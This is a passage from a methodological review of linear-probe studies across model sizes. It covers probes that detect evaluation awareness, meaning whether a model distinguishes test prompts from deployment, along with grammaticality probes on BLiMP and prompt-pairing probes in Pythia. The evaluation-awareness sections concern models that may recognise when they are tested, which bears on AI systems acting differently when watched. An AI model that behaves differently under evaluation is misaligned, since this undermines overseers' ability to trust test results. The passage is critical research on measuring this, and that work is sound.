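| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 0.075 | 0.052 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 0.077 | 0.054 |

Correlation between layers lowers every score but doesn't necessarily shrink the advantage of deep models. An 80-layer model's advantage over an 18-layer model is 0.015 if the layers are independent and 0.021 if they are correlated in groups of eight. The advantage would disappear if all models had the same number of independent stages, regardless of how many layers they had.

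Choosing the best layer also inflates the scores of probes that work. At a true AUROC of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.024. Choosing the best of three equally good, independent layers would raise the reported AUROC by about 0.02 on average, and choosing the best of ten would raise it by about 0.04. Layer selection could therefore explain a rise of a few hundredths between small and large models, but not one of several tenths.

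Using absolute distance from 0.5 is a more serious problem. An AUROC of 0.2 counts as much as one of 0.8, even though at 0.2 the probe usually ranks test prompts as more like deployment than the deployment prompts. In the coloured shapes, a score below 0.5 indicated a reversed code, the opposite of successful transfer.

An irrelevant direction can also get a high score. Suppose the test prompts are more formal than the deployment prompts, and the two averages are half a standard deviation apart along a direction that tracks formality. The AUROC is 0.64 or 0.36, depending on which way the direction points, so its distance from 0.5 is 0.14 either way. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not reduce that distance. The researchers could have fixed the probe's sign on the training entries, chosen the layer on half the test prompts and reported the result on the other half.

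The paper excludes the Qwen family from its main analysis because of unusual results, and reports that Qwen models had been trained on some benchmarks. Its appendix shows that probe scores in Qwen didn't rise with model size as expected. Excluding a family partly because its results are unusual makes the remaining trend look more regular than it is. The paper counts 15 models but names only ten outside the Qwen family, so the count may include some of the excluded ones.

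The prompt's format also affected the result. When the researchers tried three chat templates on GPT-OSS-20B, the default gave a much higher peak than the other two, even though the model's width was the same each time.

### Follow-up studies

Manek applied a similar probe to the same 400 test prompts and covered more model sizes per family. The models included Qwen 2.5 but none from the original main analysis, so the study tests whether the trend holds in other models, not whether the original scores are correct.

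| Model | Width | Layers | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 896 | 24 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 28 | 0.791 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2,048 | 36 | 0.792 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3,584 | 28 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5,120 | 48 | 0.754 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 5,120 | 64 | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 26 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 42 | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4,608 | 46 | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 16 | 0.873 |
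| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 28 | 0.694 |

The scores don't follow a general upward trend. In Gemma 2, AUROC falls by 0.17 as width doubles, a drop of more than four standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. The highest score comes from the smallest Llama model, which has the fewest layers of the 11 models. Greater width and more layers to choose from therefore don't guarantee a better probe.

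Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the benchmark. Given the first 60 per cent of a question, none of them reproduced the rest closely, and Qwen did no better than the others. All 11 models predicted the benchmark text less well than similar text from the same collection. These results are evidence against excluding Qwen for simple memorisation, though they can't rule out more general exposure to writing about AI tests.

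The best layer in Qwen 2.5 14B was the first of 48. Manek recorded the hidden states as they entered each layer, so by the paper's numbering this probe's input was the token vectors before the model had processed any context. The probe's direction came from the hidden states of answer letters, such as A and B. If every answer was one of those two letters, the direction at that layer could only be a multiple of the difference between their vectors.

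Each prompt's score would then be an average of fixed values, one per token, so the probe would be a weighted word count whose weights have no obvious connection to testing. It still had an AUROC of 0.754. The two kinds of prompt seem to differ enough in wording for an almost arbitrary word count to separate them.

Manek tentatively suggests that larger models represent the test setting more abstractly, which makes it available in earlier layers. But success at the first layer is better evidence that the probe can use surface wording than that the model represents the setting abstractly. A text-only classifier trained on the same 203 entries would show how much of the score can be explained by wording.

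A related problem is that probes can respond to a prompt's format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained logistic regressions on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from users' messages. When user messages were rewritten as benchmark questions, the probes classified 94.5 per cent of them as tests. They classified none of the conversational test prompts as tests. Rewriting user messages in an academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect.

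Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose. It misclassified only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten user messages and none of the conversational test prompts. This is encouraging, but the four groups differed in their source or in how they were rewritten, so the probe could have learned a separate cue for each. A stronger test would use new sources for all four groups.

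The original evaluation-awareness probes were not trained on the same contrast between benchmarks and chat, so they may have a different false-positive rate. But their 400 test prompts could still differ in format as well as purpose. The experiment used only one 8-billion-parameter model, so it can't show whether sensitivity to format grows with model size.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 models to classify transcripts instead of using probes. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. The largest of these gains exceeds the roughly 0.14 expected from a hundredfold increase in parameters, and it came without any change in width.

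Nayan and colleagues then used Devbunova's prompts to separate format from purpose, and several of the better models failed. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491. These results concern the models' answers, so they don't directly refute a trend in probe accuracy, but they make it harder to interpret such a trend as growing awareness of being tested.

### Grammaticality across benchmarks

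Li and Kim provide the strongest evidence of the four that larger models represent a concept more generally. They fitted their probes to 1,600 sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested them on 67 datasets from BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". For every model, they used the final layer's hidden state at the final punctuation mark, so they had no extra layers to choose from in larger models.

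The researchers repeated the fitting 100 times on different samples and compared the results with probes fitted to shuffled labels. They counted a probe as successful on a dataset if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of the shuffled-label probes, and by at least 5 points. Probes on Pythia 14M succeeded on 9 of the 67 datasets (13.4 per cent), and probes on Qwen3-14B succeeded on 63 (94.0 per cent).

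These success rates exaggerate the change in accuracy. If a model's accuracies on the 67 datasets followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, and success required 55 per cent, a rise in average accuracy from 54 to 60 per cent would double the success rate from 42 to 84 per cent. In a later comparison, probes on the five models with the strongest results averaged only 66.6 per cent accuracy on the English datasets where they succeeded. Larger models' probes work on many more kinds of error but still make many mistakes.

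The change of benchmark makes memorised words and templates an unlikely explanation. Li and Kim also fitted each probe to one type of error and tested it on others. Excluding tests on the same type lowered the success rate at the end of the sentence by only 2.2 points on average, but accuracy was 6.6 points higher within a type than between types. That gap was largest in the small and medium-sized models, as we would expect if larger models use a more consistent direction.

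They checked several alternative explanations:

- On the word just before the error, where the sentence could still be grammatical, probes scored within about 3 points of the shuffled-label probes.
- When the training set paired improbable grammatical sentences with probable ungrammatical ones, average accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 points in any model.
- When the test sentences were implausible as well as grammatical or ungrammatical, accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 points.

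None of these controls directly measures the effect of width, since shuffled-label probes should stay near chance at any width. But width can help in fewer ways when the probe is just the difference between two averages, each taken over about 800 sentences. Extra coordinates will raise accuracy on new types of error only if they tend to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in the same direction for those errors as for the ones used to compute the averages.

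Less noise in larger models could also improve transfer, even if the directions for different errors were no more closely aligned. Reporting the cosine between those directions at every size would help distinguish less noise from closer alignment.

Width isn't the only predictor of success. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest success rate in the tests across types of error, 94.4 per cent, although three models are wider. At the end of the sentence, parameter count explained 59 per cent of the variation between models. The 25 models come from five families with different training data, so this association may not come entirely from size.

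Comparing the probe with the models' own predictions is more informative. Li and Kim compared how often each model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair with how often the probe gave that sentence a higher score. The probe did up to 13.4 points worse than the model's probabilities in the smallest models, but up to 6.9 points better in some larger ones. If larger models had only learned more grammar, we might expect the two measures to rise together. The probe's relative improvement suggests that grammatical information also becomes easier for a linear probe to read from the final layer.

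Probing only the final layer could explain some of this. A small model might represent grammaticality well in a middle layer but lose it by the last one, where the hidden state is used to predict the next token. Choosing each model's best layer on separate validation data would test this without giving deeper models an unfair advantage.

### Pairings introduced in the prompt

Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia models a list that paired entities with tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the entities. They used a probe on the final token of the question to identify the correct task from 25 options. They drew new pairings for each trial, so the probe couldn't succeed by learning which task usually went with which entity.

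Ravulapalli and Chadha used a baseline of 16.7 per cent, rather than the 4 per cent expected from random guessing among all 25 possible tasks. Each prompt contained only six of the tasks, so a probe that could detect which ones were present would score 16.7 per cent without identifying the pairing.

| Pythia model | Width | Layers | Probe accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 768 | 12 | Near or below 0.167 |
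| 410M | 1,024 | 24 | Near or below 0.167 |
| 1B | 2,048 | 16 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 24 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| 6.9B | 4,096 | 32 | 0.65 to 0.71 |

The large jump in accuracy comes between 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The 1B model has fewer layers than the 410M model, so greater depth can't explain it. Width doubles at that point, but it doubles again between 1.4B and 6.9B with little change in accuracy. A steady benefit from each added dimension would not produce this pattern. Width could still matter if the model needs a minimum width to keep the pairings apart.

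Training raised probe accuracy even when width was constant. Accuracy rose at each successive checkpoint compared in Pythia 1.4B, and it also rose during training in the 1B and 6.9B models. In OLMo-2-7B, it rose again after instruction tuning, from 0.787 to 0.953. Width alone is therefore not enough to make the pairing decodable. However, these gains don't establish abstraction, because a model can learn a code that works only for one style of prompt.

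The similar scores of the three larger models may also depend on using the middle layer. In a second implementation, which chose one layer using separate data, the probe's score on Pythia 1.4B rose from 0.261 to 0.972 during training. In another analysis, a probe on the final layer scored only about 0.38 at the end of training. A comparison that used the final layer throughout, as the grammaticality study did, might therefore give a quite different size trend.

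A smaller experiment by Ravulapalli and Chadha on Pythia 1.4B raises doubts about whether probes transfer between wordings. The training, validation and test prompts were each worded differently. On trials that the fully trained model got wrong, a probe on the final hidden state was right only 14.0 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent in the second implementation, which used a different layer. The smaller experiment had only 20 training examples per answer, so scarce labels may explain much of the difference. Testing transfer between wordings at the best layer, with more labels, would show whether the larger Pythia models use a general code for pairings or one that suits a single template.

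### The missing controls

None of the four studies combines selectivity, randomised baselines and an equal-dimension comparison across one family of model sizes. Other work includes parts of that design. Gurnee and Tegmark limited the number of principal components in Llama-2, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared Pythia 160M with random networks, and Zeng and Wang measured abstraction across model sizes in their reversal-learning game. Because these studies used different concepts and models, their results can't be combined into one test.

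The grammaticality experiment would be a good place to fill the gap, since it already includes nine Pythia models with the same training data. It has results for trained networks, real labels and full-width hidden states. The missing measurements are:

- **Untrained networks.** Researchers would fit the same probes to about 20 random initialisations at every size. Good transfer from the linguistics sentences to BLiMP would show that the probes can succeed through wording and random features.
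- **Random labels that carry over.** They could toss a coin for each main verb and give every sentence with that verb the same label. The verbs would have to appear in both training and test sentences.
- **Equal dimension.** They would randomly project each model's hidden states to the same number of dimensions and repeat the comparison at several values. Pythia 14M limits the maximum to 128. Leaving it out raises the limit to 512.

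The controls also need to be combined. Even if larger trained models keep their lead over smaller ones at 128 dimensions, for example, larger untrained models might show the same lead. A combined test would require 756 probe settings per layer: one trained and 20 untrained networks at each of nine sizes, each probed with real and random labels, at full width and at one reduced number of dimensions. Each probe is the difference between two averages, so running the language models would take most of the computing time.

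Pythia 1B and 1.4B have the same width, so comparing them would provide a further check without extra work. The 25 models in the grammaticality study also include several groups of equal-width models from different families. For example, Pythia 12B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen3-14B each have 5,120 coordinates.
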